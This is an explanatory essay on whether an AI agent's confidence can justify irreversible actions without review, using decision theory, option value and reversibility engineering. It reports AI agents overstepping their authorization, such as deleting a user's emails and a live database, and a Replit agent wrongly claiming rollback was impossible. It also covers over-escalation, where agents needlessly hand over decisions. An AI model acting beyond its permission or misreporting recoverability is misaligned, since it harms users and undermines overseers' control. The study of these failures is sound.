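# Should an AI agent's confidence ever allow it to take an irreversible action without review?

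## The question and its terms

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to act on somebody's behalf, such as by running commands, sending messages, editing files or moving money. Most of these actions can be corrected. Some are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects, or can do so only with expense or delay comparable to the harm. Before taking an irreversible action, an agent can state how confident it is as a percentage. The people who design and study agents disagree about whether a high enough percentage should ever allow the agent to act without anyone else reviewing the action first.

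Suppose a company asks an agent to clear storage on its servers. The agent finds a large database whose name ends in "copy". No program has connected to it for eleven weeks, and its tables match those a live database had in the spring. The agent reports 97% confidence that the database is an unused copy and proposes to delete it. The company has no backup, so the deletion would be irreversible. This case is invented, but the press has published similar stories, including Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

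### Agents, reviews and rules

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and show that it persists among the leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own process and tool use. Tool use is what matters in the storage case. If a chatbot wrongly calls a database unused, a person still has to type the command, whereas an agent can type it itself.

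A review is a check made before an action by a person or system other than the acting agent. The reviewer must have the power to stop the action. Much of what is called oversight is not review in this sense because it happens after the action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user. At its fourth level, the user is an approver, whom the agent must ask about consequential actions. At the fifth, the user is an observer with activity logs and an emergency off switch. An observer at the storage company would most likely learn about the deletion from the log, after it had happened.

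The reviewer can be a human or a separate program that can block an action. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends an automated first pass that filters out policy violations, so that human reviewers see only the ambiguous cases. An agent rereading its own reasoning, however carefully, does not count as a reviewer. Notifying an operator does not count as review either, so the medium-risk actions that the same AWS guidance allows to go ahead with only a notification are unreviewed.

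*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes how review works on a platform for running scientific workflows. Before an agent writes a file, runs a command or submits a workflow, it can show the user the proposed action and wait for a yes or a no. Edits inside the user's own workflow and data directories go through without a prompt, but writes anywhere else in the home directory always need an answer because they could change the agent's own permission settings.

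That exception is a rule, made in advance, that a whole class of edits needs no individual check. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call such a class a "delegation envelope" and give the example of an agent that rebooks business travel. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200, but it has to ask about an international trip. The storage company could write a similar rule that lets the agent delete any database that an employee has tagged as scratch and that no program has read for ninety days. An agent that deletes a database under this rule has permission but acts without review, because nobody looks at the particular deletion.

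The dispute about confidence can then be narrowed to whether the company should add one more condition to its rule: "or the agent is at least 95% confident that nobody needs the database".

### Expected loss

Confidence here means a number offered as the probability that a claim is true or that an action will succeed. Decision theory's standard tool for using such numbers is expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as an average of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In its example, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella.

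Expected loss is the probability of a mistake multiplied by its cost. Suppose that wrongly deleting a live database would cost the company 200,000 dollars, and that an engineer's check costs 100 dollars and always catches the mistake. If the agent's 97% confidence is accurate, deleting without the check carries an expected loss of 0.03 × 200,000 = 6,000 dollars, far more than the check costs. If a wrong deletion would cost only 2,000 dollars, the expected loss at the same confidence is 60 dollars, less than the cost of the check. The two options are equal when the loss is about 3,300 dollars. When the loss is known, the same comparison gives a confidence threshold, a level set in advance above which the agent may act without review.

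The size of the losses matters as well as their order. In a second version of the umbrella case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the ranking of the outcomes (free and dry, then encumbered, then wet) but changes how much better each is than the next. This reverses the advice, because leaving the umbrella at home now scores 4.4 and taking it scores 4. The storage company therefore has to put a figure on how much worse losing live data is than bothering an engineer. The calculation above also relied on the 97% being accurate and on the engineer never missing anything.

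Both kinds of mistake occur in practice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, uses "under-escalation" for consequential or hard-to-reverse actions taken without asking, and "over-escalation" for needless requests for permission. It counted 276 instances of under-escalation and 81 of over-escalation. These counts don't measure the loss from each instance, which is needed to calculate an expected loss.

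### What the 97% is about

The agent's 97% confidence applies only to its diagnosis that the database is an unused copy. Someone reading the proposal in a hurry could easily take the 97% as covering the whole plan, but at least two other claims must also be true if nobody is to regret the deletion.

One is that the action will succeed. The diagnosis may be right while the command is wrong, because it names the wrong server or also removes a folder that the live database shares with the copy. An agent can also misjudge what the job was. If the manager who asked for more storage had old log files in mind, deleting the right database flawlessly is still a failure. OpenAI (2025) made a similar distinction, between misunderstanding a task and understanding it but making mistakes in carrying it out, in the October 2025 version (since revised) of its Model Spec, the public description of how its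 models should behave. It said the model should guard against misunderstanding by working out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and asking where appropriate, and against mistakes in execution by limiting side effects and expressing uncertainty.

The other claim is that the agent has the right to delete the database at all. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a woman who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of messages. She checks and finds that every choice was sound, since the deleted messages were promotions. But she had asked only for suggestions, and the agent's confidence that the messages were worthless, however well founded, did not give it the right to delete them.

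Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens using 286 tasks that an agent could finish either within its instructions or by overstepping them, with both paths technically open. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across four models. Because the tasks grew out of 44 documented cases of overreach, this rate is a poor guide to how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Comparisons within the experiment are more informative. Agents overstepped about as often when the unauthorised act did direct harm (17.9%) as when it did none (20.8%), and having them reason more barely changed the overall rate. An action can also be useful for a task without being permitted. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised an agent through a scripted day, and one of the planted oversteps was reading the user's bank activity to help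 with a travel budget.

Armesto and Kolb think a probability can cover whether an agent has the right to act, at least where the rules are in ordinary language and somebody has to interpret them. Their scheme uses the probability that four conditions all hold: the agent has understood the request, its evidence is admissible, its method is allowed, and it has the authority. But an agent can be 97% sure that it has permission and still not have it. They give the example of a security agent that correctly identifies a compromised machine but has no authority to delete the data on it. If the company's policy reserves deletions for the database team, further evidence that the database is unused does not change the policy.

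When several independent claims all have to be true, their probabilities multiply. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) applies this to agents that take spoken instructions. Such an agent has to be right that the speech was meant for it, about who was speaking, and about the words. With 95% confidence in each, it has only about 86% confidence in all three. In the storage case, 97% confidence in each of the diagnosis, the command and the permission would give about 91% confidence in all three. The chance of an error would roughly triple, from 3% for any one of them to 9% for the three together.

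### One case and many cases

It is also unclear what kind of number the 97% is. It may express the agent's confidence about this one database. Researchers call such a figure verbalised confidence when a model gives it in words or digits after being asked. Or the 97% may be a success rate, meaning that someone checked a thousand earlier claims of this kind and found 970 of them correct.

Philosophers have long argued over the two readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes both. On the subjective view, a probability is a degree of confidence, and it can attach to an event that happens only once. On the frequency view, it is a proportion within some class of events, which is a problem for single events. If a coin is tossed exactly once, the proportion of heads is either one or zero, whatever the coin's bias. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist,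 accepted this, holding that "probability of death" has no meaning when applied to a single person.

Calibration connects the two readings. An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that claims it holds with 90% confidence are true nine times in ten. In 1926 Frank Ramsey gave the example of someone who habitually infers that yellow toadstools are unwholesome. That person's best degree of belief that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. A stated confidence of 97% is supported by frequencies only when someone has compared the agent's past figures with what happened.

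Even then, we have to decide which past cases to count, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Suppose the storage agent has made a thousand claims with 97% confidence and 970 were correct, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. Suppose also that 900 of those claims concerned test databases, where it was right 891 times, and 100 concerned customer records, where it was right 79 times. If the database in question holds customer records, the relevant rate for the deletion looks much closer to 79% than to 97%.

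### Four answers

Existing designs and proposals for agents embody four different answers to the question of what confidence may decide.

The most permissive answer is that high confidence is enough. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) describes agents that repair faults in charging stations. They act without notifying anyone when their confidence is above 0.90, act and notify an operator between 0.85 and 0.90, and need a person's confirmation between 0.70 and 0.85. Below 0.70, a person takes over. The confidence comes from a formula fitted to 2,000 past actions with known outcomes, which is better than asking the model for an estimate. The same cutoffs would allow the deletion at the storage company, where confidence was 97%.

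A more guarded answer is that confidence is enough for some losses and for kinds of action that somebody has tested. In a conceptual paper without experiments, Armesto and Kolb propose that the confidence an agent needs must never fall as the action becomes more severe, and that a production deployment needs much more confidence than a formatting change. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach. It sorts fifteen permissions into three tiers of risk and recommends granting them at confidences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, with the highest threshold for the riskiest. Before the experiments, it also set an accuracy standard that any set of thresholds had to meet before deployment. On this view, the storage company cannot judge whether 97% is enough until it knows how much harm a wrong deletion would do and how well the agent has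 performed on deletions in particular.

Another view is that low confidence may add a review but high confidence may never remove one. In Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent hands a decision to a person if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the action is over budget. Any one of these is sufficient, so the deletion goes to a person whether the agent's confidence is 97% or 99.99%. The instructions behind *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark in which a model decides whether a background agent may proceed, come close to this view. They list low confidence as a reason to ask a human, along with destructive actions and actions that are hard to reverse outside the agent's workspace. High confidence is only one of several conditions for continuing, and another is that the action be reversible.

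Finally, the agent's confidence might play no part in the decision. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate with fixed rules that block some actions and allow others, and a person who decides on the rest. It classifies actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong. AWS classifies them similarly and requires explicit human approval for anything irreversible. Under either scheme, the deletion would wait for the same engineer whether the storage agent reported 97% confidence, reported 57%, or gave no figure.

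The last two answers agree about the 97% case but differ when confidence is low. Suppose a database meets the company's standing rule for deletion because it is tagged as scratch and has not been read for ninety days, but the agent reports only 55% confidence that nobody needs it. If low confidence can trigger a review, an engineer looks at the database first. If confidence plays no part, the agent follows the rule and deletes it.

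## What makes an action irreversible

An engineer could restore deleted data in ten minutes if the storage company had a backup. Reversibility therefore depends on the circumstances as well as the action, and it comes in degrees.

An action's irreversibility can be judged by how hard the action is to undo, how long undoing it stays possible, who can undo it, and what stays lost even then. These criteria are more useful than the literal definition, under which every action is irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working has lost the time forever.

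In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose a test for whether an agent can undo an action exactly. It can do so only if the earlier state was recorded in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. If an action fails this test, a further step may still reach an acceptable equivalent at a known cost, the repair may require a person or an open-ended effort, or there may be no repair. Under the policy they suggest, an agent may never take an action that can't be repaired on its own authority, however confident it is.

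How bad a mistake would be is separate from whether it can be undone. An agent that locks every employee out for an hour may do serious damage, even though an administrator can restore access with one command. An agent that sends a customer a message with a spelling mistake cannot take it back, but the mistake does little harm.

Whether an action counts as irreversible also depends on the expense of undoing it. If the company could restore the live database for 5,000 dollars, the deletion would be reversible. If the only way to rebuild the database were to retype it from paper invoices for 150,000 dollars, against a loss of 200,000, the deletion would count as irreversible, because undoing it would cost nearly as much as living with it. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on changing an agent's task while it is running, similarly counts an action as irreversible when no compensation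 exists or the cost of compensating is prohibitive.

### From a deleted file to a death

A deleted file is easy to recover if it has a good backup. Anyone with access can restore it in minutes for as long as the company keeps the backup, losing only the changes made after the last copy.

If nobody has ever tried to restore from the backup, it is uncertain whether the deletion can be reversed. Suppose restoring works four times in five. Wrongly deleting a file worth $10,000 then has an expected loss of $2,000, although the company believes it is risking nothing. GitLab, a software company, and DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, each discovered in an emergency that backups they had counted on were missing.

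Agents can also be too pessimistic about whether an action can be undone. An agent made by the coding company Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database and told him that a rollback was impossible. Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. The recovery took him a couple of hours, according to the technology news site The Stack.

A sent email is harder to undo because it changes what another person knows. Vanlightly notes that nobody can make an email unread once the recipient has read it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class the delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can still delete the stored message. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, instead treats a cancellation sent after a mistaken notification as compensation. Which view fits better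 depends on the email, because a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't make a disclosed salary private again.

Whether a payment can be reversed depends largely on the recipient, because the payer usually needs their cooperation to get the money back. An honest supplier, unlike a fraudster, will refund a duplicate payment within days. *Task-State Governance* counts completed financial settlements as irreversible, which seems a sensible default for an agent that cannot tell whether the recipient is honest.

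Some secrets can be made useless after they are published. A company can change a leaked password, although this does not undo what anyone did with it in the meantime. But the company cannot change a patient's leaked diagnosis, and taking down the page that revealed it does not make readers forget it.

No amount of money, speed or authority can reverse a death. Death fits a kind of irreversibility that Sunstein illustrates with the extinction of species, in which the loss differs in quality from anything that could replace it. Compensation therefore doesn't undo the loss. Such losses aren't infinitely bad, though, and people do accept small risks of death in exchange for other things.

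### The same command in different settings

A command that is usually harmless can be ruinous in some settings, so making an agent ask before it uses any command on a list of dangerous ones may not prevent every irreversible action. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had worked. Each attempt to move a file into the missing folder then destroyed the file. If the list had included "delete" but not "move", the agent could have run all of these commands without asking.

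Waghmare and Sufi found similar differences when they closed browser tabs containing unsaved text. When they reopened the tab, text in a plain box came back in full in Chromium and Firefox, but the box was empty in Safari. Text in a rich editor, the kind with formatting buttons, was lost in all three. They also tested the documented way of undoing a commit in Git, which programmers use to record changes to code. It worked in ordinary cases but lost information if the programmer had been in the middle of merging two versions.

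Toolmakers can label their tools, for example as "read-only" or "destructive", to help other software decide when to ask for approval. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own scale for 481 tools and found that 118 disagreed with their own draft ratings. Using the labels to decide approval would have let through 20 tools that their ratings would have stopped, and stopped 41 that their ratings allowed. Their ratings are not a firm standard either, since only 75 of 148 stayed the same when Sufi reviewed them again with the help of an AI. Some of the changes came from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the result, neither of which can be determined from a tool's name.

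### The value of keeping a choice open

Irreversibility also changes the expected-loss calculation. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year showed that a plain comparison of expected values can omit the value of keeping a choice open, which is called option value. The standard illustration is a forest that its owner can clear now or later but cannot restore. If the owner will know more about the forest's worth later, clearing it now gives up the chance to use that knowledge.

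The storage case illustrates this with two periods, this month and everything after. Suppose deleting the database saves $1,000 in storage this month and $9,000 later, a wrong deletion costs $200,000, and the agent's 97% confidence is accurate. Suppose also that the company's accounting program runs at the end of the month and will read the database if it is live.

| Choice | If it is an unused copy (97%) | If it is live (3%) | Expected value |
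|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10,000 | −190,000 | 4,000 |
| Keep for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a month, then decide | 9,000 | 0 | 8,730 |

Deleting the database is better than keeping it, but waiting is better than both, because the company then deletes it only if the accounting program hasn't used it in the meantime.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, isolates the part of this advantage that comes from learning. Let K be the second-period value of keeping the database and D the second-period value of deleting it. The option value is E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D]), where E is the expected value. The first term is 8,730 dollars, because the company makes the best choice after learning the facts. The second is 3,000 dollars, because a company that had learned nothing would delete the database, saving 9,000 dollars with an expected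 loss of 6,000. Learning is therefore worth 5,730 dollars. Subtracting the 1,000 dollars in storage costs from waiting leaves the advantage of 4,730 dollars over deleting now. Fisher shows that the value of learning is never negative and does not depend on a dislike of risk.

High confidence reduces the advantage of waiting because there is less to learn. If the only alternative were to keep the database for good, the company should delete it whenever its confidence was above 95%. Since it can wait and learn, it should delete immediately only if its confidence is above about 99.5%. Option value raises the confidence required for an irreversible action but doesn't rule the action out. Having an engineer check is a quicker way to get the same information than waiting.

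The argument for waiting fails if waiting brings no information, a condition that the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, states explicitly. If the accounting program would never read the database, live or not, waiting a month reduces the expected value from 4,000 dollars to 3,000. With these figures, waiting is still better if the information is imperfect, as long as the accounting run would reveal more than about 17% of live databases. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives the general rule that one should invest irreversibly only when deferring costs more than the expected information is worth. Sometimes the information comes only from acting. A company may not learn how customers will react to an announcement until it has made one, and Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that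 the argument for waiting can then disappear.

Waiting can also be irreversible. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where governments cannot recover money spent on cutting emissions if warming turns out to be mild, but also cannot reverse the warming that happens while they wait. Sunstein contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn", and argues that acting early may preserve flexibility. Suppose the storage company's disk will be full tonight and its shop will then lose every new order. Leaving the database alone would also do permanent damage, so the company would have to compare two irreversible losses, as designers of emergency devices do.

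### Making the action reversible

Engineers often try to make actions reversible. Soft deletion hides or moves data but keeps it for a fixed time. A delay window holds an email or payment so that someone can cancel it. A staged change reaches a few machines first and spreads only if nothing breaks. Vanlightly also recommends keeping old versions of data and recording each operation in a journal before it happens.

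The storage company could disconnect the database and keep it for thirty days. If the accounting program needs it, an engineer can reconnect it. The database still takes up the space the manager wanted, and the final deletion on day thirty is still irreversible, but by then the company has the information it would have gained by waiting.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built STRATUS on this principle. In this system, several AI agents repair failures in cloud services without human help. Before each repair, the system records the current state. One agent then carries out up to twenty commands while no other agent may change anything. Afterwards the system scores the severity of the failure from the number of alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines. The repair stands unless the score is worse than before, in which case an undo agent reverses the commands, latest first, and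 the repair agent can try another plan. In one example, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 30 and the undo brings it back to 15. STRATUS refuses commands that it cannot undo or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, when an agent tries to delete a file, the system moves the file to a backup volume.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on AIOpsLab, a benchmark of simulated cloud failures. When it could both retry and undo, it fixed nine of the thirteen problems. Without retrying, it fixed two. When it could retry but not undo, it fixed three, because failed repairs tended to leave the service in a worse state for the next attempt. On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS fixed nine of eighteen problems with or without undo. Restarting the failed components was enough to clear the fault in eight of the eighteen. The evidence that undo helps is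 therefore six extra problems fixed in one small benchmark.

Chen and colleagues also prove that STRATUS never leaves a service with a worse severity score than it had at the start. The proof assumes that undo works perfectly and that nobody else is changing the system. Waghmare and Sufi tested cases where the second assumption fails. An agent edited a file, and someone else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit every time. A more careful procedure removed only the agent's edit, but it could not do this when both edits affected the same line.

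The severity score also misses damage that takes time to appear. Deleting the storage company's database might not trigger an alert until someone tried to read it weeks later. STRATUS would not undo the deletion, and the company could recover only if it still had the backup.

Some jobs require actions that can't be undone, and an agent that refuses every such action can't do those jobs. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate that searches for a sequence of steps to reverse each proposed action. The gate scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. It was tried with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and business. Four of the weaker models did better on the airline tasks, but the strongest model's score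 fell from 0.66 to 0.54. These scores show how the gate affected the agents' performance on their tasks, not how much harm it prevented.

Effects outside the system are the hardest to reverse, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rollback may not cover them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback, and even fewer could reverse an external effect such as a payment. Delaying payments and emails can help, but only if someone checks them before they go out.

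## The argument that enough confidence is enough

The basic case for letting a confident agent skip review is that nobody who decides on an irreversible action is ever certain. Some actions stay irreversible however well engineers prepare for mistakes, and somebody has to decide whether to take them. An engineer who approves a deletion has looked at the evidence and judged a mistake unlikely enough, and so did whoever wrote the company's rule for scratch databases. If a 1% chance of error is acceptable when an engineer estimates it, the same chance should be acceptable when an agent does, as long as the agent's estimate is right. Checking anyway takes money and attention that could prevent more harm elsewhere.

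### Acting or refraining

Suppose first that there is no reviewer, so the agent can only act or do nothing. Let p be the probability that the action is right, G the gain if it is right, and L the loss if it is wrong. Doing nothing is worth zero. Acting has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L, which is above zero when

p > L / (L + G).

The confidence an agent needs depends only on the ratio of the loss if it is wrong to the gain if it is right. If the two are equal, the agent should act whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If the loss is nineteen times the gain, it needs 95% confidence. That was the storage company's threshold when its only options were to delete the database now or keep it for good, because it stood to lose $190,000 or gain $10,000 by deleting it.

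*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gave a general version for software that sorts cases into two classes when one kind of error is worse than the other. In this version, doing nothing can also have consequences, so L becomes how much worse acting is than not acting when acting is a mistake, and G becomes how much better it is when acting is right.

Elkan's example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card purchase. Approving a legitimate purchase earns the bank 2% of the price, and refusing one costs it $20 because the refusal annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the whole price, while refusing one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. For a $100 purchase, L is 120 and G is 22, so the bank should approve if the purchase is at least 84.5% likely to be legitimate. For a $1,000 purchase, L is 1,020 and G is 40, and the threshold rises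 to 96.2%. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 purchase that is 95% likely to be legitimate.

### Adding a reviewer

The option of declining to make a decision comes from research on character recognition. In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out when a character-recognition machine should decline to answer, and he developed the rule further in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for declining, the machine should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the threshold is 80%. The machine should then answer whether the probability is 88% or 96%, so following Chow's rule requires only determining which side of the threshold the probability is on.

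*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for agents built on language models. If a mistake is four times as bad as handing the decision to a person, the agent should act alone when it is at least 75% likely to be right. The threshold assumes that handing the decision over removes the risk of a mistake.

Real reviewers miss things. Let c now be the cost of a review in dollars and d the probability that it catches a mistake, and assume for the moment that it never blocks a right action. A right action then goes ahead with or without review, so G makes no difference to the choice. A review costs c and reduces the expected loss by (1 − p)dL. Skipping it is better when

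1 − p < c / (dL).

Suppose an engineer's quick look costs $50 and catches 60% of mistakes. The table shows how confident the agent must be to skip it.

| Loss if the action is wrong | Highest acceptable chance of error | Confidence needed to skip review |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 in 6 | 83.3% |
| $5,000 | 1 in 60 | 98.3% |
| $200,000 | 1 in 2,400 | 99.96% |
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 99.992% |

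The storage agent's 97% would be enough only if a wrong deletion cost less than about $2,800.

Requiring review of every irreversible action leads to an odd result. Suppose an agent is 97% sure that a deletion is correct, and the engineer who reviews it finds nothing wrong. Because the engineer misses four mistakes in ten, there is still about a 1.2% chance that the deletion is a mistake, and the company lets it go ahead. Now suppose the agent is 99.9% sure of a second deletion, and its confidence is accurate. The company holds this one for review, although it is already about twelve times less likely to be a mistake than the first deletion was after review. Review would make the second deletion safer too, but if a mistake costs $5,000, a $50 review prevents an expected loss of only $3. If the agent were 90% sure of an action and a mistake would be equally costly, the same review would prevent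 an expected loss of $300.

Accurate confidence matters most when reviewers are scarce. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) treats choosing which machine-read invoices and bank statements to send to people as a problem of limited review capacity. If agents propose a hundred actions a day and an engineer has time to check twenty, checking twenty at random wastes much of the engineer's day. With accurate confidence and the size of each possible loss, the engineer could tell which twenty to check.

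The agent can also choose not to act. Suppose the gain G is $500 and the loss L is $5,000. Review is better than doing nothing when pG − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c is above zero, which here requires confidence above 82%. The agent should therefore drop the action below 82%, ask for review between 82% and 98.3%, and act alone above 98.3%.

Doctors have a similar rule. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower threshold the doctor withholds treatment, between the two the doctor orders a test, and above the higher one the doctor treats without further testing. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program from the late 1990s that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut also used two thresholds, and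 it did nothing, asked, or went ahead depending on how likely it was that the user wanted a meeting scheduled.

### Who does the calculation

A company can calculate the threshold in ordinary software or leave the language model to weigh the possible losses itself. Derner (2026) tested the first approach on instructions to robots in *CATWAY*. The operator assigns a loss of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction, 2 to asking about an unsafe one and 1 to asking about a clear one. Carrying out an instruction instead of asking therefore increases the loss by 18 if the instruction is unsafe and reduces it by 1 if it is clear. When those are the only two possibilities, the robot should act if the instruction is more than 18/19, or 94.7%, likely to be clear.

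Derner ran the system with three small language models that read written descriptions of scenes. On household instructions, the system's average loss was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, including a model given the costs in its prompt. The system carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. Its advantage was less consistent in new settings, where the system did significantly better in about half the comparisons and never significantly worse. It also needed eleven model responses for each decision instead of one.

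Leaving the trade-off to the model was less reliable in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments. They gave eight models decisions such as predicting whether a lender would approve a loan, and told them how accurate a prediction would be. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half its decisions. The estimates ranged from 53% to above 100%, meaning some models would hand over most decisions even if their predictions were always right.

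Telling a model the penalties for a mistake and for asking helped only sometimes. When a mistake was penalized four times as heavily as asking, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, made the better choice 62% of the time. Stating this ratio in the prompt raised that to 64%, and also letting the model reason at length raised it to 79%. After training on worked examples of the calculation, it was almost always right, even on a kind of decision not in its training. The model can learn the calculation, but in these tests it was given the accuracy figure.

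### Poor reviews and very large losses

As d approaches zero, review stops being worth its cost. With a $5,000 loss and a $50 review, the company should skip any review that catches fewer than 1% of mistakes, whatever the agent's confidence. Even then, the agent should act only if it satisfies the rule for acting or refraining, which requires about 91% confidence when the gain is $500. If a company's reviewers are useless and the possible loss is $1 million, it should find better reviewers or give up the action.

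A larger loss raises the threshold towards 100%. Doubling the loss halves the chance of error the company can accept without review. The threshold stays below 100% for any finite loss, but a large enough loss will raise it above any fixed confidence below 100%, making review worthwhile.

Reviewers also block actions that were right. Lonkar recommends recording how often reviewers change correct output, as well as how often they catch or accept mistakes. If f is the probability that a review blocks a right action, the review also costs pfG in lost gains, and skipping it is better when

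(1 − p)dL < c + pfG.

If reviewers block one right action in ten, the threshold for a $5,000 loss and a $500 gain falls from 98.3% to 96.7%, so the storage agent's 97% would be enough. For a $1 million loss, the threshold barely moves, from 99.992% to 99.983%. The same allowance appears in medicine. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* gives equations for when a doctor should treat a patient without a tuberculosis test, and they account for both the test's misses and its false alarms.

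A reviewer who can correct an action is more useful than one who can only stop it. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* considers a voice agent that can ask the user what they meant. If the answer settles the matter, the agent avoids the loss from a wrong action (C) and gets the gain from the right one (G). It should act without asking only if its confidence p is at least 1 − κ/(G + C), where κ is the loss from asking. With G = 1 and κ = 0.3, the agent needs 85% confidence to take a reversible action with a loss of 1, and 97% to take an irreversible one with a loss of 10. If an answer settles the matter only 60% of the time and the agent otherwise does nothing, the thresholds fall to 65% and about 94%.

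### A thousand actions

Even at 99.9% confidence, mistakes become likely when an agent acts thousands of times, as it may. If an agent takes 1,000 irreversible actions, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. That leaves a 63% chance of at least one irreversible mistake. Review would reduce this risk but not remove it. A reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes raises the chance that none gets through to about 67%.

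Repetition doesn't by itself change whether review is worth the cost. Reviewing all 1,000 actions costs $50,000. If each disaster costs $5,000, the reviews prevent an expected $3,000 of damage, so the company should still skip them. If each disaster costs $1 million, they prevent an expected $600,000 of damage and are worth doing. A company that wants a 99% chance of no disaster across all 1,000 actions needs each action to be about 99.999% safe.

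The 37% figure assumes that the failures are independent. If the agent acts on 1,000 servers based on the same belief, the actions either all succeed or all fail. There is then a 99.9% chance of no disaster and a 0.1% chance of 1,000 disasters at once. The expected number of disasters is one in both cases, but few companies would be indifferent between them.

An error can also lead to later errors, as when an agent deletes a backup because it wrongly recorded the week before that nobody needed it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by assuming that each unreviewed action does more harm as the share of unreviewed actions rises. Without this effect, a company should review nothing if the expected harm per action is below the cost of a review. With the effect, the best share of unreviewed actions is 78% when harm is a third of the cost of a review, and 8% when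 harm is 80% of that cost. These figures depend on how fast errors are assumed to spread, but they show that leaving many actions unchecked can do a lot of harm even when leaving any one of them unchecked would do little.

### Five premises

The argument for skipping review depends on five premises.

1. The confidence is accurate, so that of a thousand such actions with 99.9% confidence, about one goes wrong.
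2. The confidence covers the whole action, including the command and the permission as well as the diagnosis.
3. Somebody can state the losses, and the losses are finite.
4. The company knows what a review would do, including how often it would catch a mistake or block a right action.
5. The number does not change because the agent's autonomy depends on it.

If the confidence is inaccurate, the agent skips the wrong reviews. Suppose it reports 98.5% confidence for an action with a possible $5,000 loss, when the true figure is 96.5%. It then skips a $50 review that would have prevented an expected loss of $105. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best rule when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold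 for each class of case.

Confidence in only part of the action has a similar effect. The voice agent's three 95% confidences combine to 86%, which is just enough for the reversible action in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* but far too little for the irreversible one.

Uncertainty about how many mistakes the engineer catches matters less in the $5,000 case. The threshold is 96.7% if the engineer catches 30% of them and 98.9% if the engineer catches 90%.

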